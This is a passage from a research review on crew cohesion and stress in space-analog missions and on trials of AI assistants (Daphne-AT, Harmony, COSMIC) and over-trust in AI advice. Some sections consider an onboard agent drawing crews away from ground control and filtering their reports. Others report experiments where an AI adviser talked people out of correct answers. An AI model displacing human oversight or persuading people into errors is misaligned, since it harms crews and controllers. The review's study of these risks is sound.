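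Support from crewmates scored 34.7 on average and support from family and friends 33.4, so home remained almost as important a source of support as the crew. The organisation scored 27.3 and the public 17.9. Support from all four declined with time. In a model based on the 44 people who rated the sources separately, support from crewmates fell by about 1.4 points per 100 days, compared with a little over three points each for family and friends and for the organisation, and 8.5 for the public.

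Individual crews differed from these averages. In SIRIUS-19, support from crewmates rose as support from home fell, as though one was replacing the other. The crew of SIRIUS-21, which stayed twice as long, showed this pattern less clearly. Ratings of the organisation also rose at times. One rise in SIRIUS-21 came soon after ground control fixed a computer fault the crew had reported. This may mean that useful help strengthens the relationship more than friendly messages do.

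People who felt better supported by their crewmates reported less stress in the evening, but not in the morning. Ten extra points of support went with about four points less evening stress on a 100-point scale. This is a correlation, and the effect could run either way, since tense people may find their crewmates less supportive or drive them away. Bell and colleagues tested support from crewmates separately, but not support from family and friends, so their results do not show that calls home are less useful against stress than support from crewmates.

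Average stress in these crews fell slightly over time, but it rose at HI-SEAS, a dome 2,500 metres up the Mauna Loa volcano in Hawaii. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* (Rosenberg, Jannasch and colleagues, 2022) covers three crews of six who lived there for eight or 12 months. All messages took 20 minutes each way, and HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* describes the crews as having almost full control of their operations. Each crew shared 1,300 square feet (120 square metres) with thin walls, and each member had a private room smaller than a walk-in closet.

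Rosenberg and colleagues combined questionnaires with measurements of hormones in hair and urine, sleep, activity and heart rate. They classed each measurement as stressed or not and tracked the percentage that were stressed. From this they describe four phases. The crews began alert and confident, then became frustrated. After the halfway point, their shared routines started to break down. In the last quarter, some people went to bed late and others got up early to have time alone. Reported stress climbed between the fifth and seventh months and stayed high.

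Bell and colleagues may have found different results because most of their participants went home after 45 days, while the trouble at HI-SEAS began after about six months. However, the data behind the four phases are incomplete and inconsistent. All 18 people answered questionnaires, but only 12 gave urine samples, ten have sleep records and four have heart-rate records, and one crew had to switch wristband brands partway through. The percentage of stressed readings could therefore shift because the mix of measurements changed.

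*Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion* (Basner, Rennie and colleagues, 2026) records more directly who spent time with whom at Concordia station in Antarctica. The researchers gave wristbands that detect one another by Bluetooth to the 25 people who spent the winters of 2015 and 2016 there, and 21 wore them enough to be included. In both winters, the crew spent less time together in the second half. One crew member mixed with the others as much as anyone for three months and then withdrew.

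A wristband has an indoor range of 10 to 20 metres and records the same contact whether two people are chatting, arguing or working silently in adjoining rooms. Basner and colleagues compared the readings with the station doctors' ratings of how easy each person was to live with, and found no consistent relationship. In the first winter, the people most central to the group's contacts tended to get worse ratings. Keeping to oneself may help avoid friction in a crowded station, and some of the more sociable people may have been hard to live with.

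Cohesion may not help isolated crews work better, though it may still matter a great deal to how they feel. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* (Bell, Brown and Mitchell, 2019) reviewed 72 sources on teams that live and work together. More cohesive teams performed better among firefighters and special forces. But for one set of Antarctic stations, the estimated correlation between cohesion and performance was −0.10, with a plausible range from −0.46 to 0.28, so cohesion could help isolated crews' work, harm it or make no difference.

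### Does morale dip in the third quarter?

According to a popular claim, morale in isolated crews sinks just after the halfway point, as people realise how much time remains, and recovers near the end, when they can see the finish. *During the Long Way to Mars*, a study of mood and hormones in the Mars-500 crew, notes that several polar studies reported this pattern. If the pattern were reliable, planners could schedule extra support for the third quarter.

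To confirm the third-quarter effect, a study has to find both a dip in the third quarter and a recovery in the fourth. Basner and colleagues compared the four quarters of the Mars-500 mission and found no such effect in any measure. Depression scores were higher in the second half than in the first, mainly because of one man, but they were very low throughout. At HI-SEAS, conditions worsened after the halfway point, as expected, but the crews did not recover in the last quarter.

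The 2019 review by Bell and colleagues found no clear third-quarter pattern in overall mood. Negative feelings rose in the third quarter in three of the seven teams with suitable data, but this is weak support because the third quarter would be the worst for about two of seven teams by chance alone. *Human social isolation and stress*, another systematic review, describes the third-quarter effect as still controversial.

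The best quantitative evidence for the third-quarter phenomenon, a drop in mood during the third quarter of a mission, comes from ships. *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms* reports that, among Chinese sailors on a long voyage, more than 70% had symptoms that grew during the first half and eased during the second. The paper treats this as the third-quarter phenomenon, but symptoms that peak at the midpoint are already improving in the third quarter. The sailors also worked rotating shifts that did not follow a 24-hour day, which could have affected their moods.

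The claim therefore fails as a general rule. Elapsed time may matter more than the fraction of the mission completed. In their review, Bell and colleagues noticed that both teams isolated for a year or more had a spike in bad mood at around one year. On an 850-day flight to Mars, that would be about two months before the third quarter begins on day 425, so a support plan built around the third quarter could come too late. A plan that assumed a recovery at the end might stop too early.

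### What small crews in safe habitats can show

A six-person crew counts as one case in a study of crew behavior, even if its members complete hundreds of questionnaires. Mars-500 and SIRIUS-19 each studied one crew, and the HI-SEAS stress study adds three. These five crews show that detachment can occur among healthy, well-trained people and how it unfolds, but they are too few to establish how likely a given crew is to detach or how much of the effect comes from the communication delay.

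The institute in Moscow screens out very anxious candidates, as space agencies do, so its volunteers are reasonably representative of astronauts, though not of the public. Individuals still differ widely. More than half the variation in the Mars-500 crew's self-reports came from stable differences between the men. Because there were only six of them, replacing one could have changed the averages considerably.

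Simulations cannot easily reproduce the danger of a real mission, partly because volunteers can leave. In an earlier Moscow simulation, one man left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party, and someone left SIRIUS-21 early as well. Simulations therefore tend to lose the people whose situation has become unbearable, whereas on the way to Mars those people would still be on board and their crewmates would have to find a way to live with them.

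Safe habitats could either exaggerate or understate how detached crews become from ground control. A real ship breaks down more often, and a crew with a failing pump has good reason to call the engineers. Crews contacted the ground more around the simulated landings, which suggests that they turn to it when the work demands it. But real danger would make late or outdated advice more harmful, and a crew that had suffered from such advice might stop asking for it.

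Crews drift away from ground control even without an AI companion, so a crew that has one would be expected to send fewer messages in its fourth month than in its first anyway. To show whether the companion made a difference, a study would have to compare that crew with similar crews that have no companion.

### How an AI agent might change the pattern

The studies above did not measure how an AI agent affects a crew's contact with ground control or support between crewmates. Researchers have tried AI assistants in some of the same habitats, mostly to see whether they help with tasks. The claims below are therefore inferences from how crews behave without such an agent.

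An onboard agent would answer in seconds, while a crew near Mars would wait up to 44 minutes for ground control's reply, plus the time controllers need to think. Crew members would ask the agent first, and many of their questions would never reach Earth. The SIRIUS-19 crew already reported fewer problems and made fewer requests as time went on, and an agent could make that decline faster and larger. Controllers would then know less about the ship and give worse advice, so the crew would have even less reason to consult them.

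The agent might also ease the kind of mistrust that arose in Mars-500. Some of that mistrust came from waiting for confirmation, and a crew member who gets a prompt answer on board may be more patient with ground control. But crew members may find the agent's confirmation as reassuring as a controller's, even though it is not an independent check, least of all when the agent proposed the idea.

An AI companion could increase the number of reports a crew sends. The SIRIUS-19 crew chose video over text partly because it took less time, so effort matters, and a companion could reduce it by drafting the daily report from the ship's data and the crew's remarks. Ground control would know more about the equipment, but it would hear about the crew from the companion, and crew members who knew that the companion helped write the reports might stop confiding in it. The number of messages would then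 be a misleading measure of contact, because it could rise while the crew themselves told Earth less.

Evening stress was lower among people who felt supported by their crewmates. If crew members spend their evenings talking to the agent instead of their crewmates, both they and those crewmates may lose some of that support. The HI-SEAS crews were already keeping separate hours by the last quarter. A companion available at any time of night would make it easier to avoid the others and less urgent to settle a quarrel with them.

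For some crew members, an AI companion may have little human contact to replace. Two men in Mars-500 were often awake with nobody to talk to while the others slept, and two of their crewmates carried most of the crew's conversation. A companion could keep the first pair company and give the second pair a rest. It might also encourage a withdrawn person to rejoin the group. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that crews could use something like a coach to keep them focused on shared goals during the difficult middle months, and an AI agent could perhaps do this.

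Of these possibilities, less contact with ground control seems the most likely, because the communication delay already discourages crews from contacting the ground and quick answers from an onboard agent would discourage them further. Existing evidence gives little reason to expect support between crewmates to increase rather than decrease, or the reverse. A useful trial would independently record technical and personal problems and note whether each crew member first told a crewmate, the ground or the agent. It would also need to last well beyond six months, roughly when the HI-SEAS crews started to become less cohesive.

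## Trials of AI assistants with simulated space crews

Three research teams have given AI assistants to simulated space crews and recorded how well people worked with the assistants or what they thought of them. Daphne-AT diagnoses faults in life-support equipment and has no social role. Harmony answers technical questions aloud. COSMIC comes closest to a dual-role agent, because its developers want crews both to confide in it and to use it for practical help. The evidence is strongest for Daphne-AT and weakest for COSMIC, although COSMIC's trial is the most relevant to the combined role.

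### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

Daniel Selva, an aerospace engineer at Texas A&M University, leads the NASA-funded Daphne-AT project. Daphne-AT receives live readings from a simulated life-support system and compares each one with its normal range. When a reading leaves that range, it warns the crew, matches the pattern to known faults and suggests a procedure. For instance, if carbon dioxide is rising while oxygen falls, the unit that removes carbon dioxide may have failed. The crew decides what to do and carries out the repair.

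Daphne-AT takes most of its answers from a knowledge graph, a database that records how things are related. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes one with several hundred entries and links. It covers the parts of the life-support system, the faults each part can develop and the procedures for fixing them, and the team took most of it from procedures already in use at NASA's HERA habitat. Crew members can also ask questions in ordinary language. At first Daphne-AT matched these to fixed templates, so it could answer only what its developers had foreseen. A large language model now handles the questions, Selva explained in This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025), but it still looks most things up in the knowledge graph, which makes it less likely to invent an answer.

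*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* describes the first full experiment, which took place in a laboratory. Josan, Dutta and colleagues recruited 12 people with an average age of 25 and a background in science or engineering. Each participant worked through five faults with Daphne-AT and five without it, in a virtual 3D copy of the HERA equipment. On average, they correctly resolved 4.1 of the five faults with Daphne-AT and 2.7 without it. If Daphne-AT made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 500 experiments.

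Participants also reported that the work felt easier, with average workload falling from 66.0 to 45.5 out of 100 on NASA's standard questionnaire. The effect on situational awareness, meaning how well people felt they understood what was going on, was less certain. The early results showed a small rise that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant change in the total score, although participants did better on the parts about understanding and demands on attention.

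More than 70% of the 12 participants (at least nine) considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy. Selva told This Week in Space that it "pretty much always provided the right answer", so their trust was warranted.

### Daphne-AT in HERA

The team then tested Daphne-AT in HERA, where crews of four live for 45 days. In the first mission, from October to December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. Afterwards the crew worked together on six more complex faults, again three with Daphne-AT and three without.

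In early 2022, Selva and colleagues reported that all their results so far showed significant improvements. Over the whole HERA study, however, using Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long crews took to resolve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering's news service. The large gain seen in the laboratory had disappeared. The news service gave no times, so variation between people may hide a modest speedup or slowdown.

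Selva favours the explanation that the HERA crews had better reference material to use when they worked without Daphne-AT. The students in the laboratory had to search a manual of about ten pages. The HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart, like those used on the space station, that lists each fault, the readings that reveal it and the procedure that fixes it. For a simple or familiar fault, reading a chart may be quicker than consulting an assistant. Selva expects Daphne-AT to help more with complicated or unknown faults, but describes this as a hypothesis.

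Selva's explanation is plausible. Daphne-AT's knowledge came largely from HERA's own procedures, so for many faults it probably gave the crew little information that wasn't already in the chart. The group sessions used harder faults, so if Selva is right, Daphne-AT should have saved more time in them than in the individual sessions. Separate results for the two types of session would provide a partial test.

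The crews were also older, more experienced and better trained than the students. *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) classes the students as novices and the HERA participants as experts. The crews had 45 days to get to know the equipment, while the students had about two hours in the laboratory. Because the crews had both more experience and the chart, the results can't separate the effects of the two. Giving the chart to a group of students would be a simple way to find out which mattered more.

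The chart matters for over-trust as well as for speed. A crew member who doubts Daphne-AT's diagnosis of a known fault can look it up on the chart in seconds. Unknown faults aren't on the chart, so the crew has less to check the assistant's diagnosis against. If Selva is right, these are also the faults for which an assistant is most useful.

#### What the trust scores mean

*Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) compares trust in the two settings. The standard error in the last column shows how far the average might be off because only a few people took part.

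| Setting | People | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, working alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, working as a crew | 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 |

The scores come from a questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about an automated system from 1 to 7, five expressing distrust and seven expressing trust. Josan does not explain how she combined the ratings. Someone who gave the neutral rating of 4 throughout would score 28 if only the trust statements counted, 8 if the distrust ratings were subtracted from the trust ratings, and 48 if the distrust ratings were reversed and everything was added up. A score of 30.67 could therefore mean mild trust, strong trust or outright distrust. Distrust is unlikely, since most of the laboratory group called Daphne-AT trustworthy, but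 the scores don't establish how much people trusted it and are useful only for comparing one setting with another.

Even the comparison is weak. The laboratory average is 4.72 points above the average for individuals in HERA, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.1. A difference generally has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and this one is only 1.1 times. Selva also reports no significant difference in trust between the laboratory and HERA.

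The rise of 4.65 points between individual and group sessions in HERA is about as large, and just as uncertain. The same 16 people gave both sets of ratings, so a proper test would use each person's change, which Josan does not report. If the rise is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The group sessions came later, when everyone had more practice with Daphne-AT, and crewmates may also have reassured one another that it was right. Only the second would be a concern, because the four crewmates would then not be judging the system independently.

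Scores differed much more between individuals than between settings. With 16 people, a standard error of 3.03 implies that scores typically lay about 12 points from the average. Selva noticed that a couple of airline pilots were more reluctant than others to use the assistant. At least one of them was also the mission commander and felt responsible for keeping control. A reluctant commander could help keep the crew from trusting the assistant too much, but could also come into conflict with crewmates who trust it more. Selva mentions no such dispute in HERA.

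The number of crews in the study is unclear. Josan counts four missions and 16 people, while Texas A&M Engineering counts eight crews of four. Both may be right, because Selva told This Week in Space that the team ran two studies in HERA. Josan's four missions made up one year-long campaign, and NASA also planned four missions for its 2024 series, so two studies of one campaign each would include eight crews. If so, the trust scores come from the first campaign and the finding about resolution times comes from both. But by "two studies" Selva may have meant the individual and group sessions, which would leave the count of eight crews unexplained.

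#### A nearly perfect assistant

The team did not vary Daphne-AT's accuracy in these experiments. Crew members could reject good advice but almost never had the chance to follow bad advice. Selva says trust grew fairly quickly, and in these experiments it was safe for crews to trust the assistant. A crew that accepted every diagnosis without thinking would have scored as well as one that checked them all.

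Researchers who want to study over-trust have to plant errors deliberately, because even a less accurate assistant might make none in the few times each participant uses it. A participant in the first HERA mission used Daphne-AT on six faults, three alone and three with the crew. If it had been wrong one time in ten, the participant would still have had a 53% chance of seeing no mistakes, or 94% if it had been wrong one time in a hundred. Selva's group has since varied Daphne's accuracy and found that trust rose and fell with it. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertain diagnoses, but in a laboratory and not with an isolated crew.

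Like crews in other simulations, the HERA crews were in no real danger. Selva accepts that this changes how people behave, but the direction of the change is hard to know. Someone who was actually short of breath might check a diagnosis more carefully, or might follow the first instruction offered.

### Harmony at the Mars Desert Research Station

Harmony is a voice assistant for crews who lack the expertise for a task and cannot get quick help from Earth. Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu tested it with four women and three men, aged 21 to 31, who spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah (*Human-AI Interaction in Space*, 2025). Hilgers belonged to the same crew, so the volunteers may have rated it more generously because it was a colleague's project.

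A crew member clicked a mouse and asked a question. Software on the laptop turned the speech into text, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo model wrote a short answer, and a synthetic voice read it out. The team had first built a version that ran entirely on the local computer, but switched during the mission because GPT-3.5-turbo was faster and gave more relevant answers. Like CIMON's software, GPT-3.5-turbo needed a live connection.

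Hilgers and colleagues gave the volunteers 15 situations, five in each of three sessions, and asked them to put a suitable question about each to Harmony rather than raise problems of their own. Some were imagined emergencies, such as a dislocated shoulder, a failed water supply and a suspected case of hypothermia. Others involved pancakes made from dried ingredients, a quiz or a relaxation exercise. The volunteers rated the answers and could try again if they were dissatisfied.

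They also filled in a questionnaire about the experience four times: a week before the mission, and on its fourth, eighth and twelfth days. By the last session they were outdoors in heavy suits and very tired. They rated each quality from −3 to +3, and every average stayed above 0.8, the level at which researchers usually call a rating positive.

Harmony became more attractive to its users as the mission went on. By the end they found it more likeable than they had before the mission, and their rating of how stimulating it was rose from 1.64 on the fourth day to 2.18 on the twelfth. Over the same period they came to see it as less dependable, less useful and less adaptable. They also rated its content as less trustworthy than they had before the mission.

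One of the ratings that rose was "trust", which in this questionnaire means confidence that one's data are safe and will not be misused. The rating for accuracy, "trustworthiness of content", fell, so the rise in trust does not mean that participants found the answers more accurate.

These seven people grew fonder of Harmony while trusting its answers less, which bears on the conjecture that affection for a companion protects trust in the operator. The evidence is slight. The trial lasted only twelve days, and people may separate affection from trust less well after confiding in an agent for a year. Harmony also did not act as a companion, apart from hosting a quiz and leading a relaxation exercise. The questions changed each session, and the last session covered water purification and hypothermia, so perceived trustworthiness may have fallen because the questions were harder and the errors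 more serious.

Average confidence in Harmony's answers was 65.6% on a scale up to 100%. Hilgers and colleagues collected ratings of quality but did not check the answers against an expert's, so it is unclear how often the answers were correct and whether that confidence was too high. The volunteers were satisfied at the first attempt 71% of the time.

The ratings for individual questions are more worrying than the average. Answers on purifying water were rated lowest for quality, at 1.86 out of 5, and only two of the seven volunteers were satisfied at the first attempt. Answers on learning a language were rated next lowest, at 2.21. Yet these two questions had the second- and third-highest confidence ratings of the 15. In a water emergency, a whole crew could fall ill if they trusted a poor answer.

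The ranking is weak evidence because it depends on small gaps, with confidence varying only between 58% and 71%. Hilgers and colleagues also report that volunteers repeatedly doubted the answers about water unless they knew the subject. Each confidence rating was supposed to be a whole number, but seven whole numbers cannot average 63.69, the figure given for the pancake question. The label on the chart could even mean the model's confidence in itself. The non-experts' doubts are perhaps more useful. They were right to be cautious, but a crew member who doubts an answer and doesn't know enough to replace it is still in difficulty.

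### COSMIC at LunAres

A group from the University of Kent and King's College London is testing COSMIC (Companion System for Mission Interaction and Communication) at LunAres, a simulated space base in Poland. In their paper *COSMIC*, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026) present the system as the first emotionally intelligent AI companion of its kind in such a setting. They want crews to see it as "both an emotional confidant and a functional asset".

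COSMIC converses using a large language model, presumably GPT-5, since its developers cite OpenAI's documentation for that model. It has a short-term memory that keeps a single conversation coherent and a long-term memory of earlier events and personal things the crew member has told it. The long-term memory lets it refer to last week's quarrel or a sick parent and build what Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues call a "shared history". An image-generating model animates a face for the user, matching its expression and posture to the emotional tone of the conversation.

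COSMIC can also call up tools for comfort, including guided meditation and relaxing media, and step-by-step procedures for simulated spacewalks, taken from standard training material. It is an operator only in a limited sense, because it tells people what to do next but its developers describe no fault diagnosis or control over equipment. A wrong step in a spacewalk procedure could still kill someone on a real mission.

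Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues expect practical support and emotional conversation to strengthen each other, creating a "trust-building" dynamic. They also predict that the bond will deepen as users come to associate the agent with a name and an identity. They present this as a benefit, but the same dynamic could lead a crew to over-trust the agent's technical advice because its conversation is friendly.

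COSMIC is not meant to replace professional care. The crew member leads the conversation, and COSMIC avoids probing. The COSMIC team removes names from the conversation logs and deletes the audio once software has transcribed it. These measures protect privacy and limit intrusion, but they would not stop a crew member from choosing to rely on COSMIC too much.

#### The pilot results

Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues plan to have up to 30 people use COSMIC for at least 20 minutes a day on 14-day missions, then compare them with earlier crews from a University of Central Florida dataset. The study does not randomly assign people to use COSMIC or go without it, so the groups may differ in habitat, schedule, selection or anything else that has changed since the earlier missions. If the COSMIC crews are less lonely, it will be hard to attribute the whole difference to COSMIC.

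Only pilot results are available so far. Average loneliness fell from 40.4 before the mission to 36.6 afterwards, on a scale from 20 to 80. Average stress fell from 18.4 to 17.0, on a questionnaire whose usual version has a maximum of 40. The fall in loneliness is large enough to matter if it is real.

But these are before-and-after comparisons with no control crew. People about to enter a sealed habitat with strangers may be tense, and people who have just come out may be relieved and have made friends. Either would lower the scores even if COSMIC had no effect. The change in stress is also less than half the usual spread between participants.

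Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues do not state how many people took part in the pilot, but it is fairly safe to infer from the results that there were five raters. Participants rated COSMIC on 16 adjectives, and all 16 averages are exact multiples of 0.2, as they would be if five people had each given a whole number. The spread of the ratings also fits. For example, "warm" has an average of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 0.45, which four ratings of 2 and one of 3 would produce. With so few people, one participant who had a bad week before the mission could account for much of the improvement.

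The same ratings show little sign that the crew became attached to its companion. COSMIC scored 4.40 for "friendly" but only 2.20 for both "trustworthy" and "warm". It scored 1.40 for "real" and 3.20 for "weird". The paper doesn't give the scale's range, but no average is above 4.40. On a separate questionnaire, overall trust was 3.62 and distrust was 2.08, which Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues call cautious but favourable. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing what each questionnaire asked. "Trustworthy" was listed with social qualities such as "likeable" and "friendly", so people may have taken it to mean sincere rather than accurate.

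COSMIC also did poorly on a version of the questionnaire that Harmony's users filled in. It scored well for being easy to understand (1.45), but only 0.10 for attractiveness, and people found it slightly unexciting (−0.20). Harmony, which had a voice but no body and ran on a much older model, scored 2.18 for attractiveness in its last session. Different people rated the two, and Harmony's users knew one of its makers. Still, an expressive face and a long memory evidently do not guarantee that a crew will enjoy an agent's company.

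#### Longer conversations, and no measure of dependence

In a summary for the 2026 International Astronautical Congress, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues describe a later stage of the project, a 12-month study now under way in which 60 participants use COSMIC for 30 minutes a day. They report that conversations grew longer over time and participants felt less isolated, but give no figures for either. Participants also said COSMIC's consistent memory and personal help mattered to them at stressful moments.

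Longer conversations might be a sign that participants find COSMIC useful, but they could also be an early sign of emotional dependence. Participants may also talk more because they have got used to the face or have less and less else to do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need other information, such as whether participants were upset when COSMIC was unavailable and whether they spent less time with their crewmates.

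The team has not described any measure of dependence. It plans to record loneliness, stress, mood, sleep, heart rate and team cohesion, and later to use a scale that measures how strongly the user bonds with the agent. A strong bond is not in itself dependence. The cohesion scores could help, because they might show that a crew member had turned away from the others and towards COSMIC. Instruments for measuring dependence directly already exist and have been used in randomised studies of companion apps on Earth.

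Participants also lose COSMIC at the moment when they get everyone else back. Whatever distress the loss might cause is likely to disappear in the pleasure of going home. A more informative study would withdraw COSMIC partway through a mission and see how the crew coped, much as a computer fault on a real flight might do. (It would need the participants' consent, and people who expect to lose a companion may hold back from it.)

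Even in the full study, each participant will spend little time with COSMIC. The team expects more than 250 hours of conversation in total by 2027, or a little over four hours per participant. A crew member who talked to an assistant every night on a flight to Mars could spend about a hundred times as long.

### How far the results carry over to current models

| | Daphne-AT, laboratory | Daphne-AT, HERA | Harmony | COSMIC pilot |
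|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | About two hours | 45 days per crew | Two weeks | 14-day missions planned |
| **People** | 12 | 16 for trust; apparently 32 for times | 7 | Probably 5 |
| **Source of answers** | Knowledge graph | Knowledge graph | GPT-3.5-turbo | Apparently GPT-5 |
| **Compared with** | Same people without it | Same people without it | Ratings before the mission | Scores before the mission |
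| **Planned test of wrong advice** | No | No | No | None reported |
| **Measure of dependence** | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Harmony gave some poor answers, but these were accidental, and no one recorded whether the crew would have acted on them. None of the trials can therefore show how often an isolated crew follows wrong advice. The longest trial lasted a month and a half, while relations in the HI-SEAS crews began to deteriorate after about six months.

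The age of the models also limits these trials. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and even GPT-5 came out more than a year ago. Results about the quality of answers go out of date fastest. A current model would be unlikely to leave five out of seven people dissatisfied with its first advice on purifying water, so the moderate confidence of Harmony's users is a poor guide to how a crew would regard an agent built in 2026.

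Making an assistant more accurate does not necessarily make over-trust less likely. Harmony's users rated its content as less trustworthy over time, perhaps because it made mistakes they could see. If an agent errs only once a month, its crew has far fewer chances to learn that it can be wrong, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle, so trust could rise faster than reliability.

Daphne-AT's failure to save time in HERA may not carry over to newer assistants either. It could diagnose mainly the faults in its knowledge graph, and many of those were also on the chart. Selva said in August 2025 that AI agents could not yet reason or plan well enough to take over from mission control, and that this would require another generation of AI. Models have improved a great deal since then. An agent that can diagnose an unfamiliar fault from first principles would do something a chart cannot,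 and a crew would have much stronger reasons to rely on it than the HERA crews had to rely on Daphne-AT.

COSMIC's cool reception is not reassuring either, because developers are working to fix the faults people found in it, an unreal face and an odd manner. If that strangeness kept the pilot crew from growing attached, a more lifelike version could be better company but also harder to give up.

The findings about people are likely to last longer than those about software. A commander who feels responsible for the ship will probably still want to keep control, and crewmates will probably still differ widely in how much they trust the same agent. A better model might widen those differences if the people already inclined to trust it come to rely on it completely while the pilots keep checking its work.

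## Laboratory experiments on trusting AI advice too much

Researchers measure over-trust by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. The trials with simulated space crews included no deliberately wrong advice, but many laboratory and online experiments did. Participants in those experiments followed a great deal of it, especially if nobody told them afterwards whether the advice was right. The evidence that people follow more wrong advice from a friendly agent is weaker, and most of it comes from studies of a friendly manner rather than a long relationship.

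### How researchers count over-reliance

A crew that follows 90% of an agent's advice may be judging it well or trusting it too much, so experimenters report separate rates for right and wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two best candidate answers to questions on which the model was unsure. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The rates would be equal if people couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and 100% and 0% if they could tell perfectly, so these people could tell the difference only slightly. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

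Some people would make the same mistake without any advice, so an experiment also needs a control group that sees none. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people who saw the AI's suggestions made more errors on the questions it got wrong than the control group did.

Wrong advice is hardest to catch when it agrees with a person's own first guess. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions with help from a model called Theta. When Theta was wrong, they answered only 24.6% of the questions correctly. They were also slightly more confident than when it was right, and spent about eight seconds less on each question. Theta's wrong answers may have matched their intuitions. A crew could make the same mistake with a fault that has an obvious but false explanation.

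Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence. Psychologists were studying it in aviation long before language models existed. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did simulated flight tasks with an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted it. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot guide, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

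### Explanations and accuracy in spacecraft fault diagnosis

The experiment closest to a spacecraft setting comes from the group that built Daphne-AT. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, asked 30 people to diagnose faults with an AI agent's help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone did one session in which the agent explained its recommendations and one without explanations. The researchers counted and timed the correct diagnoses, and used questionnaires to measure trust, workload, situational awareness and confidence.

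People performed better with explanations, and their trust, situational awareness and confidence were higher. When the agent was less accurate, people did worse and felt less sure of their answers, but they did not trust the agent significantly less. Its accuracy also affected their workload. Perhaps people with a poor agent blamed themselves, or thought the faults were hard.

The finding about accuracy is less certain than the one about explanations. Each person worked both with and without explanations, so differences between people largely cancel out, but accuracy was compared between separate groups of about ten people. In the first laboratory test of Daphne-AT, individual trust scores were typically about ten points from the average. If they varied as much here, two groups of ten would have to differ by about nine points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Selva's group has also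 reported that trust rose and fell with Daphne's accuracy, so accuracy may have a real effect that this experiment was too small to confirm.

Other experiments suggest that explanations also increase trust in wrong diagnoses. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations increased reliance on the AI even when it was incorrect. In a more recent study of skin diagnosis, a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, according to Digital Health Insights. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1%, the largest drop with any kind of AI help in the study. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the lay participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

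People may not read an AI's explanations closely enough to find flaws in them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time many participants spent on the explanations. A crew member might be reassured because the AI gave an explanation, without checking whether it is sound.

### Learning whether to trust a language model

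An isolated crew would have months to learn how reliable its agent is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this from experience. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind.

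The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder by using as the fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Students were on average 95% sure of their answers beforehand.

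| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and correct, with feedback | Sure and correct, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| **Half right** | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Always wrong** | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The last two columns show the share of students whom the adviser talked out of a correct answer in conversation. Students learned to discount a bad adviser when they received feedback, but without it, the adviser's constant errors made no clear difference (the gap between 38% and 48% is within the range of chance). Students also placed high trust in the adviser from the start and withdrew it only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

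The 67% is the most worrying figure for an isolated crew. Two out of three students abandoned a correct answer because four conversations had given them good evidence that the adviser was reliable. An operator that has been right for a year would have a far longer record.

Conversation added to the adviser's influence. In the third experiment, a one-line message giving only the adviser's answer changed 17% of students' final answers, while a conversation changed 42%. In a fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

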